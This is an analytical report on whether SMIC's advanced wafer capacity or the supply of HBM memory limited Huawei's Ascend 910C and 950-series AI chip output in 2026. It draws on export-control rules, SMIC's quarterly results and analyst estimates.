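# SMIC manufacturing capacity as a limit on Huawei's Ascend AI chip output in 2026

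## What Huawei forecast and how an Ascend chip is made

Ascend is a line of AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Data centres use them to train and run AI models. Most of the world buys chips for this work from the American company Nvidia. Huawei designs the Ascend chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. US export controls bar Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, so its main supplier is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry.

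The usual figure for Huawei's 2026 AI chip revenue comes from the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, published on 1 May 2026. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, the newspaper reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders already received. Arámburo's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* relayed the figures the same day for Reuters, which could not immediately verify them.

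The $12 billion is based on orders, so it measures demand as it stood in spring rather than how many chips Huawei can make. A company normally books revenue only when it delivers, so the orders become 2026 revenue only to the extent that finished chips leave the factories by December. According to National Technology News' *Huawei set to capture ‘largest share’ of China’s AI chip market*, the Financial Times also reported that Huawei could raise the forecast if it scaled up production. If that is right, customers were ready to buy more than the forecast covered, and supply was already limiting it.

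The claim that Chinese fabs (chip factories) "can barely keep up" comes from the headline of an early May Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The article itself doesn't repeat the phrase. It compiles earlier reports on the orders, SMIC's expansion plans, its poor yields, an estimate by the bank JP Morgan of how long an Ascend chip takes to make, and doubts about the supply of memory. It includes no figure for how full SMIC's production lines were and no comment from SMIC. The headline is a reasonable inference from this material, but half of the material is about things other than SMIC's capacity.

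Better evidence came in September, when Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters at the company's annual Connect conference that Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce and that he wanted its suppliers to expand faster, according to a transcript on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*, 2026). In a second transcript, on the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix, Xu also said that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even inside China (凤凰网, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". A few weeks earlier, Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, had reported for the trade paper DIGITIMES that the 910C, the older of Huawei's current chips, was already unavailable.

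The shortage is believable because Huawei's customers want such large systems, although Huawei has some interest in describing its chips as scarce. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told the same session that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training very large models within two years. He said a suitable cluster would have roughly 200,000 chips, so six clusters would need about 1.2 million.

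### The chips on sale in 2026

In shipment figures, an "Ascend chip" means the finished, packaged processor together with its memory. The package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of patterned silicon that do the calculating. Memory around the logic dies holds the model and supplies them with data. The fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic dies.

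Three products matter for 2026: the 910C, which Huawei sold in quantity in 2025, and its successors, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. Xu (2025) announced both successors in a 2025 conference keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. They use the same logic die but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for recommendation systems and for running models, above all for "prefill", the stage in which a model reads the user's input. The 950DT is for training and for "decode", the stage in which a model writes its answer piece by piece. Decode and training move far more data in and out of memory, so the 950DT has faster memory.

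In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's prospects against Nvidia, the research group Epoch AI estimated the silicon inside each package. The table combines these estimates with Huawei's specifications.

| Chip | Main use | Logic dies per chip | Memory | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Training and running models | Two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM, about 3.2 TB/s | In volume in 2025 |
| 950PR | Prefill, recommendation | Two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB of cheaper memory, 1.6 TB/s | Mass production from March or April 2026 |
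| 950DT | Decode, training | Same as the 950PR | 144 GB of HBM, 4 TB/s | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The exact type of the 950PR's cheaper memory is uncertain. Xu called it a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. In March 2026, sources told Reuters that the standard card carried traditional DDR memory, the kind found in ordinary computers, and that a premium version would carry HBM. Epoch AI studied a purported photograph of the chip and judged that the memory modules sat too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It concluded that they were probably closer to LPDDR, a low-power type common in phones. If the standard 950PR needs no HBM, an HBM shortage cannot stop Huawei from making it.

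The main production target also comes from that March report, Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Customers had received samples in January, and full shipments were to start in the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware later gave the same number and timetable, and Epoch AI took the number from Tom's Hardware. All three therefore rely on what those two people said about Huawei's plan before volume shipments had begun.

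The reports differ on when mass production started. Reuters' sources expected it in April, while the Financial Times reported in May that it had begun in March. These accounts may not conflict, since "mass production" can refer to the first large batch of wafers or to the first large batch of finished chips, which comes months later. Eric Xu said in September, as reported by both 虎嗅网 and 凤凰网, that the quantity of 950PRs on the market was still not very large. He added that systems with the 950DT were in testing and would ship at scale around the end of the year or early in 2027. On that timetable, most 950DT revenue would fall outside 2026, and the year's total would depend on the 950PR and the 910C.

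### From wafer to working system

Chip manufacture begins with a wafer start, when the foundry feeds a blank silicon disc, 300 mm across, into the production line. Analysts measure a factory's capacity by the number of wafers it starts per month. SMIC divides its advanced wafers among several companies, and among different products for the same company, so Huawei's own phone processors compete with its Ascend chips for wafers. The share that goes to one customer or product is its allocation. Ascend output can be limited by too few wafers in total or by too small an allocation.

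The foundry then prints the circuits onto the wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern into the material beneath or deposit new material, and the cycle repeats many times. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which draws very fine lines in a single exposure. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and build up its finest layers from several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so the same machines finish fewer wafers, and each extra step adds another chance of error. SMIC makes Ascend dies this way on a 7nm-class process. The number is a generation label and does not correspond to any measured length on the chip.

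When the wafer is complete, a tester touches fine probes to each die and records which ones work. The share that work is called the yield. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer ruins any die it affects, and a large die is more likely to be affected than a small one. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei cut the logic die from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. After testing, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and the bad dies are discarded.

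Huawei can also skip these steps for some of its chips by using a stock of dies that TSMC made for it earlier, which analysts call the die bank. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in breach of export controls, and they expected the bank to run out within nine months. The dies can be used in the 910C and the earlier 910B but not in the 950 series, so they cannot contribute to the 750,000-unit plan.

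Memory comes from different factories. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM, most of it from Samsung, before US controls on HBM sales to China took effect at the end of 2024. The main domestic source is CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, which was only beginning to produce HBM at the start of 2026. HBM requires its own wafers, lithography and testing. Manufacturers must also do the delicate work of thinning the memory dies, stacking them and running vertical connections through the stack.

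A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them, and then encloses the assembly. Some assemblies fail, which wastes more than a bad die on a wafer does because good dies and memory are lost too. Analysts therefore state packaging losses separately from yield. JP Morgan estimates that a chip takes around eight months from wafer start to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware.

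Huawei then mounts the chips on cards and in servers. For its largest customers, it joins the servers into what it calls a SuperPoD, many cabinets of processors that work as one computer. The 910C version holds up to 384 chips. Xu said in September 2025 that more than 300 had been deployed. A year later Huawei put the number at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each one was full, the SuperPoDs added in those twelve months used roughly 270,000 chips, which is a useful lower bound on 910C deliveries because it is based on Huawei's public count. The 950DT version holds up to 8,192 chips linked by optical cable. A shortage of optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back, can delay such a system even when all its processors are ready.

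Reports on Ascend output can be confusing because some count dies and others count chips. A 910B holds one die and a 910C holds two, so the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that 2.9 million TSMC dies would make about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a 2025 Bloomberg report of a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including enough for about 600,000 910Cs. If all 1.6 million dies went into two-die chips, they would make at most 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million finished chips, which would take about 3 million dies, almost twice as many as in the plan Bloomberg reported. Making 750,000 950PRs would likewise take 1.5 million good logic dies, plus some extra to cover packaging losses.

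### The input that runs out first

A chip needs all its parts, so the scarcest part, called the binding limit, determines how many chips can be made. Increasing the supply of any other part only adds to inventory.

A chip like the 910C has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. (The second number follows from the estimate by Patel and colleagues that 13 million stacks would suffice for 1.6 million 910Cs.) Before packaging losses, output is the smaller of good dies divided by two and stacks divided by eight. If Huawei had 2 million good dies and 4.8 million stacks in a year, the dies would be enough for 1 million chips but the stacks for only 600,000, leaving 800,000 dies unused. Getting 10 per cent more dies from SMIC would not change output, while 10 per cent more stacks would raise it to 660,000. With 2 million dies, the die supply would limit output only if Huawei had more than 8 million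 stacks, and any stacks beyond that would go unused.

Patel and colleagues thought Huawei was in the first of these situations in 2025. They expected SMIC to produce enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of the TSMC stock. But they forecast shipments of only about 805,000 Ascend chips, because there was not enough HBM to finish the rest. These figures are estimates from their firm's model, not counts of actual dies.

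The 950PR and the 950DT, both in Huawei's 2026 range, use the same supply of logic dies but different memory. When HBM is short, Huawei can put more dies into 950PRs, which probably do not need HBM, until the dies run out too. HBM could then limit output of the 950DT while SMIC's wafers limit output of the 950PR in the same quarter. These limits can also change during the year as stockpiles run down and new factories open.

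Eric Xu was asked in September what the main bottleneck was, and he did not name one. According to 凤凰网, he said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the rest of the world's, pointed to the high prices that makers of memory and optical modules could charge, and predicted that global supply would catch up with demand around 2029, perhaps later in China. His answer is consistent with both explanations that analysts have offered. One is that SMIC's advanced wafer production limits output, because Huawei cannot get enough good dies from it to fill its orders. The other is that SMIC can supply the dies, but memory (especially HBM) or some other part runs out first.

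## The view that SMIC's factories set the limit

The case for SMIC as the binding limit starts from the fact that Huawei has only one large supplier of new logic dies. Nvidia can order from TSMC, which has far more advanced capacity, but Huawei has to rely on what James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, called "China's only 7nm-class foundry". However many customers are waiting, Huawei can't increase its chip output quickly unless SMIC can quickly make more advanced wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a July commentary for DIGITIMES, argued that this capacity shortage is a more immediate obstacle to China's effort to replace Nvidia than any weakness in chip design.

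McGuire made a longer version of the argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argued that US and allied export controls have held back both the quality and the quantity of the chips that Chinese factories can make. He wrote after the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. He opposed that decision and wanted the controls to stay.

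### Export controls on chipmaking machines

The controls matter most in lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. Without EUV, SMIC needs immersion DUV machines for the finest layers of a 7nm-class chip. These machines have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Dry DUV machines, the other main kind, print coarser lines.

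Since September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its better immersion models, the NXT:2000i and its successors. A year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Neither rule covered dry machines. The requirement lets the government refuse an export when a machine might go to an advanced production line, without banning all exports of these models.

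American rules cover other steps in the process. US companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and since October 2022 they have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips. The same rules restrict Americans from servicing equipment in those factories. The US government also put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American goods. In 2024 the government added some SMIC affiliates under "Footnote 5", which extends the requirement to certain foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. In its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), published in August, SMIC includes both listings among its risks and warns that stricter licence reviews could leave it short of equipment, parts, software and servicing.

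The controls leave SMIC with the machines it already has but make it hard to add more, and multipatterning reduces the number of wafers each machine can process. As a hypothetical example, suppose an immersion machine can make 100,000 exposures a month. It can process 5,000 wafers if each needs 20 exposures, but only 2,500 if multipatterning raises that number to 40. To increase its output of advanced wafers, SMIC must obtain more immersion machines, move some from lines that make older chips, or run its existing ones for more hours.

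Chinese suppliers are trying to fill the gap in lithography machines. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment showed a model of its next lithography platform at a trade fair in November. The company said that several units had run reliably on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers and had helped to produce more than 10 million wafers. But the platform uses dry lithography, which can print only the coarser layers of an advanced chip. That may free some immersion machines for the finer layers, but it can't replace them altogether.

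Even when SMIC gets the equipment, a new line takes more than a year to become useful. On the company's August earnings call, managers said that it typically takes about 16 months from building a line to releasing it for customers' products, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026), a transcript of the call. They said that AI demand had risen materially since February and that SMIC was adding equipment in response, but that capacity would grow steadily and could not surge. At the usual pace, a line begun in February 2026 would be ready around June 2027, so SMIC had to meet 2026 demand, including Ascend orders, almost entirely from lines that it had already built or started.

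SMIC's spending also fell behind its plan. In February the company expected capital expenditure in 2026 to roughly match the previous year's $8.1 billion, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026). It spent about $4.5 billion in the first nine months, so reaching the original figure would require about $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly twice as much as in any earlier quarter of the year. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-CEO, said in November that equipment was scarce worldwide and some delivery dates were uncertain, as reported in 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). He said this could disrupt the year's spending but would not affect the company's expansion plan. A worldwide equipment shortage is a different cause from export controls, though for SMIC the two may be hard to tell apart. The spending also covers equipment for every kind of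 chip SMIC makes.

### Two million chips and 4 per cent of the computing power

McGuire's article projects Huawei's chip output under two scenarios. The median scenario starts from 400,000 chips in 2025, the high end of public estimates, and assumes that output grows from there. The other, which he called aggressive, doubles every number and gives the article's figure of two million chips in 2026. He did not mean that figure as a forecast. He made the scenario generous to Huawei to show that his conclusion would hold even if most analysts had underestimated Chinese production.

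| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips, assumed | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chip count as a share of Nvidia's (aggressive) | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's (aggressive) | 5% | 4% | 2% |

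The row for relative chip counts is calculated from McGuire's assumptions. The last row is his own result, although elsewhere in the article he gives about 5 per cent for the 2026 scenario. In the aggressive scenario, the number of chips Huawei makes rises from less than a fifth of Nvidia's to two fifths, but its share of computing power falls by more than half because McGuire expected Nvidia's chips to improve much faster. When he wrote, he estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

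His main conclusion, that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, therefore depends heavily on the quality of each chip. Export controls affect quality too, because they keep SMIC on a 7nm-class process while TSMC moves to newer ones. But Huawei's chip revenue comes from customers in China, many of whom can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Huawei could fill all its orders with 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, and even a larger share might not be enough if orders were higher. The computing-power comparison therefore doesn't show whether SMIC makes enough dies for $12 billion of sales.

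The chip counts can't settle it either, since McGuire used them as inputs to his calculation rather than deriving them from SMIC's wafers. Both scenarios split the 2026 total equally between the 910C and the 950 series, which gives half a million 950s in the median case and a million in the aggressive one. Huawei's reported plan for 750,000 of the 950PR lies between them. At two logic dies each, the two million chips in the aggressive case would need at least 4 million good dies, two and a half times as many as in the plan Bloomberg reported.

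McGuire's one piece of evidence about SMIC itself is that the two 950 chips on Huawei's roadmap have less processing power than the older 910C. He thought this might mean that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume, and possibly that TSMC had made most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies. If he is right about TSMC, Huawei's past shipments are a poor guide to what SMIC can do, and the limit should tighten as the die bank runs out. That would strongly support the SMIC view. However, the lower processing power may only result from the smaller die, which Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose to improve yield. McGuire also cited SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast of an HBM shortage, which points to a different limit.

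### Fifteen designers and one set of production lines

The fifteen chipmakers in Liang and Li's headline would all need some of SMIC's advanced capacity, so Huawei could run short even if SMIC's total output grew. But the number of chipmakers doesn't show how much capacity they need, because a start-up testing its first processor needs few wafers, while Huawei's plan requires well over a million good dies.

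In August, an analyst asked SMIC how it divided capacity among consumer, industrial, car and AI customers. Management said it honoured long-term commitments first and would not take capacity from committed partners to give it to newcomers who paid more, according to Dolphin Research. SMIC named no customers. If it applies the same policy to its 7nm-class lines, Huawei, a large and established customer, should be among the best protected, and newer chip designers would bear most of the shortage. A long queue for those lines would then be evidence that advanced wafers were scarce in China, but not that Huawei got fewer than it needed.

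Liang's August report that the 910C had sold out bears more directly on the question because it concerns Huawei's own product. The summary added that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, so buyers had reason to want both. The 910C could have sold out because SMIC supplied too few wafers, Huawei moved wafers to the 950PR, HBM ran short, or the TSMC die bank ran out, as Patel and colleagues had expected it to do by about June 2026. All of these explanations except the HBM shortage are consistent with SMIC's wafers being the limit by late summer, since Huawei would move wafers between products only if it lacked enough for both.

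### What SMIC's 2026 results measure

SMIC's results are the most reliable public numbers on the company, and they appear to support the view that its factories are full. The first two columns below are from SMIC's second-quarter filing (2026), and the third is from 凤凰网财经's report on the company's third-quarter announcement, *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
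|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.51 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Gross margin | 20.1% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Monthly capacity, 8-inch equivalents | 1,078,250 | 1,096,500 | 1,116,800 |
| Wafers shipped, 8-inch equivalents | 2.51 million | 2.87 million | 3.03 million |
| Utilisation | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Capital expenditure | $1.56 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.09 billion |

SMIC measures capacity in 8-inch wafers and counts each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 of them. Its second-quarter capacity for all kinds of chips was equal to about 487,000 12-inch wafers a month.

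The second quarter was SMIC's first with revenue above $3 billion. Shipments rose 14.4 per cent from the quarter before, although capacity grew by less than 2 per cent. According to Dolphin Research, managers said on the August call that customers had wanted wafers urgently, so SMIC had concentrated on wafers near the end of the production line and slowed some new ones. It could not keep doing this without eventually disrupting the flow of wafers through the factory. 第一财经 reported Zhao's explanation that SMIC made room for urgent orders in the third quarter by starting fewer engineering wafers, which it uses for development. Utilisation reached 97.3 per cent, above the 95 per cent or so that SMIC had planned in order to keep some capacity for research.

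SMIC's average price per wafer also rose, by 5.7 per cent in the second quarter and 1.8 per cent in the third, partly because the mix of products changed. Managers said in August that they had begun discussing increases around February and had asked for higher prices only where capacity was tightest, and not for phone or display-driver chips. They also said that "capacity is insufficient" overall. Because SMIC fixes the price when it starts a wafer, many wafers shipped in the second quarter were still sold at old prices, so the increases reached revenue gradually.

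These are the results of a foundry with very little spare capacity, but they cover the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. SMIC defines utilisation as all the wafers it produced divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter, and this average is a poor guide to any small part of the company. Suppose the 7nm-class lines were a tenth of SMIC's capacity. The company would report 93.7 per cent if those lines ran at 100 per cent and everything else at 93 per cent, but also if they ran at only 60 per cent and everything else at 97.4 per cent. In the first case Huawei might be very short of wafers, and in the second SMIC would have idle advanced capacity.

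In 格隆汇's *中芯国际赵海军：Q3客户对人工智能配套芯片需求超过公司预期* (2026), Zhao attributed much of the third quarter's new demand to BCD, specialty memory and controller chips, where demand grew faster than expected. BCD is a process that combines ordinary logic with parts that can handle high voltages, and it is used mainly in power management. Zhao called all these 人工智能配套芯片, "AI supporting chips". Ma translated this as "AI-related chips", which a reader could easily take to include processors like the Ascend.

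Supporting chips do simpler jobs around the processor. Managers said on the August call that a single rack with 72 AI processors could need more than 16,000 power components. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) that such chips mostly use processes of 28nm and older, and that these are SMIC's core business. Orders for them don't use capacity on 7nm-class lines, although the two may compete for SMIC's spending and new machines. AI demand can therefore fill SMIC's factories even if Huawei doesn't order more Ascend wafers.

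Hua Hong, China's other big foundry, specialises in older processes, but it ran at 102.9 per cent of its rated capacity in the third quarter, fuller than SMIC, 第一财经 reported. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said that AI was helping more than half of its end products. The AI boom was evidently enough to overload a foundry that doesn't mainly make advanced processors, so SMIC's 97.3 per cent can be explained without an Ascend shortage.

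SMIC's revenue categories also reveal little about Ascend production. The company divides wafer revenue by wafer size and by use, such as phones, computers and industry, but not by process generation, and it has no category for AI processors. The share from smartphones fell from 21.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 14.3 per cent a year later. That category includes all kinds of phone chips, so the fall doesn't show whether any advanced wafers became available for Ascend. The broker Everbright Securities understood the capacity freed by weaker phone demand to be going mainly to specialty memory and BCD, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026). The report also described a still-widening gap between demand for AI supporting chips and SMIC's capacity to make them.

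None of this rules out a shortage of Ascend wafers. In August SMIC's managers said that AI was raising demand for both advanced computing chips and simple power circuits, while 28nm and 40nm processes benefited more slowly. They named computing as one of the tightest areas. This was the closest SMIC came in its 2026 statements to confirming that demand was straining its most advanced lines. The company would probably not say much more, since American sanctions give it good reason not to publicize its 7nm-class work. The main research projects listed in its interim report all use 28nm or older processes.

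Zhao's November forecast also gives the SMIC view some support, at least for later years. He said the industry expected capacity to be very tight in 2027 and to stay so until the middle or second half of 2028, according to 第一财经. He thought the supply of AI-related memory might roughly match demand after that, while computing chips or their supporting chips could still be scarce. If so, factories like SMIC's would still limit output after memory no longer did. For 2026, his forecast had both factory capacity and memory in short supply.

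## The view that memory and other parts set the limit

On this view, Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of dies, though SMIC's factories may well be busy. Patel and colleagues made the fullest case for this in September 2025, when they forecast that SMIC would soon make more Ascend dies than Huawei could pair with HBM. They also argued that the US government should keep all foreign HBM out of China and put CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List.

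### The HBM forecast for 2026

Their calculation starts with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China had already bought. By their count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks. About 7 million of these arrived in December 2024, after the US announced controls on the 2nd and before the compliance deadline on the 31st. Other suppliers and routes raised the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

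They expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on Chinese-made HBM and whatever it could smuggle. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. They gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, the top of which would take 2.4 million stacks.

In their model, SMIC's dies were far more plentiful than HBM. From their estimates of SMIC's advanced wafer output, they calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had the 40 million HBM stacks required. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if they had greatly overestimated SMIC's output. With only a tenth as many dies as they estimated, Huawei would still have enough for 500,000 910Cs, but enough domestic HBM for at most 300,000.

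They also pointed to the 2025 trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or allow sales of lithography machines. This suggests that Chinese officials saw memory as the more urgent shortage, although they may also have asked for what they thought they could get.

The argument was weaker on alternatives to HBM. Patel and colleagues considered two cheaper kinds of memory, LPDDR and the GDDR used in graphics cards, and judged both too slow for leading language models and for serving models on a large scale. Huawei then built its highest-volume chip of 2026, the 950PR, with memory that was probably of this slower type.

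### How the forecast compares with 2026

Epoch AI agrees that HBM is Huawei's main bottleneck, but its median estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is far above the limit implied by the SemiAnalysis forecast. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. Epoch AI calculated its estimate by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. In the table, HBM2E and HBM3 are successive generations of HBM, and XMC is a smaller Chinese memory maker.

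| Chip | Type of memory | Where the memory comes from | Estimated chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | Probably CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Mostly HBM2E | Samsung stacks bought before the controls | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM3 or better | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM3 or better | Smuggling | 80,000 |

If these estimates are about right, Patel and colleagues were close on how many chips Chinese HBM could support but wrong about the total. They said Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Half of the estimated 1.5 million chips need no HBM, and most of the rest use foreign stacks that lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected.

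The agreement on Chinese HBM is weaker evidence than it looks. The 950DT has four stacks rather than eight, so 240,000 of them take about a million stacks, half of what SemiAnalysis forecast for CXMT. Epoch AI also based its estimate on SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It then allowed five months from wafer start to finished chip, so most of the added wafers would start too late to become chips within the year. The timing of the increase and the five-month delay together cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

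The 910C figure depends on how much of the old stock was left. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracted the memory used to make about 300,000 910Bs, which hold four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them takes 7.6 million if a fifth of assemblies fail in packaging and their memory is lost. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough to assemble another 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

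Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory spared part of the stock in 2025, which accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs in the table. It inferred the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative. The estimate depends even more on the assumed share of the 13 million stacks that went to Huawei. If Huawei had received all of them, the same calculation would leave memory for 540,000 910Cs instead of 280,000, before counting smuggled memory.

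A teardown of the 910C found foreign memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei presents the memory in the 950 series as its own. In his 2025 keynote, Xu called both types HBM. The 950PR uses the low-cost type, HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses the faster type, HiZQ 2.0. Xu said HiBL was more cost-effective than HBM3E, the generation after HBM3.

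Reuters noted in September 2026 that Huawei had not said where or how either type of memory is made. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that Huawei had developed both with CXMT. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT could supply the 950PR's memory, since CXMT was already making LPDDR in large amounts at the start of the year. It considers a custom CXMT design possible. As late as 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) described Huawei as shipping its own HBM without a named source.

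Designing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can help Huawei with the shortage only if a factory can make the memory in volume. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported in late November that Huawei would disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. This engineering news has no bearing on how many HBM stacks Huawei can get this year.

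Huawei may be trying to secure factories too. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relayed claims that the company is building and running memory plants through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled firm in Shenzhen, partly to obtain its own HBM. Huawei denies the claims. Even if they are true, the plants would make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and someone would still have to stack it to make HBM.

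So the HBM shortage probably doesn't limit 950PR output, provided Epoch AI is right about the chip's memory. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PRs still need 96 million GB of memory, about four times as much as 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each. But CXMT already runs large production lines for ordinary memory, while it is only starting to make HBM.

The memory limit applies to the 950DT as well. Huawei's documents list a 96 GB version alongside the 144 GB one, both at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version probably has four complete stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, because a chip with one of its four stacks disabled would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s. CXMT is more likely to manage the shorter stacks in volume. Huawei can't use its old Samsung memory for the 96 GB version, which needs 24 GB stacks, because the Samsung stacks hold only 16 GB.

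### CXMT's output and yield

No published figure shows how many HBM stacks CXMT made in 2026, but reports on its progress suggest it made few. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company had delayed HBM3 to the second half of the year. Wccftech, citing DIGITIMES, reported that CXMT had supplied HBM3 samples to Huawei as a step towards large-scale production.

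On 31 August the technology news site The Information reported, in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E and planned to expand production in 2027. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Yim's summary for Reuters. Several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products as early as 2027.

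According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, two people told Reuters in October that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the market leader. At those yields, CXMT gets roughly a third as much usable memory as SK Hynix from the same amount of production. One of the people expected limited production to begin within two months. This seems to conflict with the August report that production had already begun, unless the earlier output was mainly for samples. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* reported that CXMT was making limited amounts in early December.

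The samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E, one of the people told Reuters. That might be enough for Huawei's 950DT, which Epoch AI thinks needs at least HBM3. CXMT has not disclosed whether any customer has approved its HBM3E, according to The Investor, a Korean business site. The reports do not name Huawei among the companies testing it, although their lists are incomplete. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, but that share would be too high if CXMT supplied Cambricon and T-Head first.

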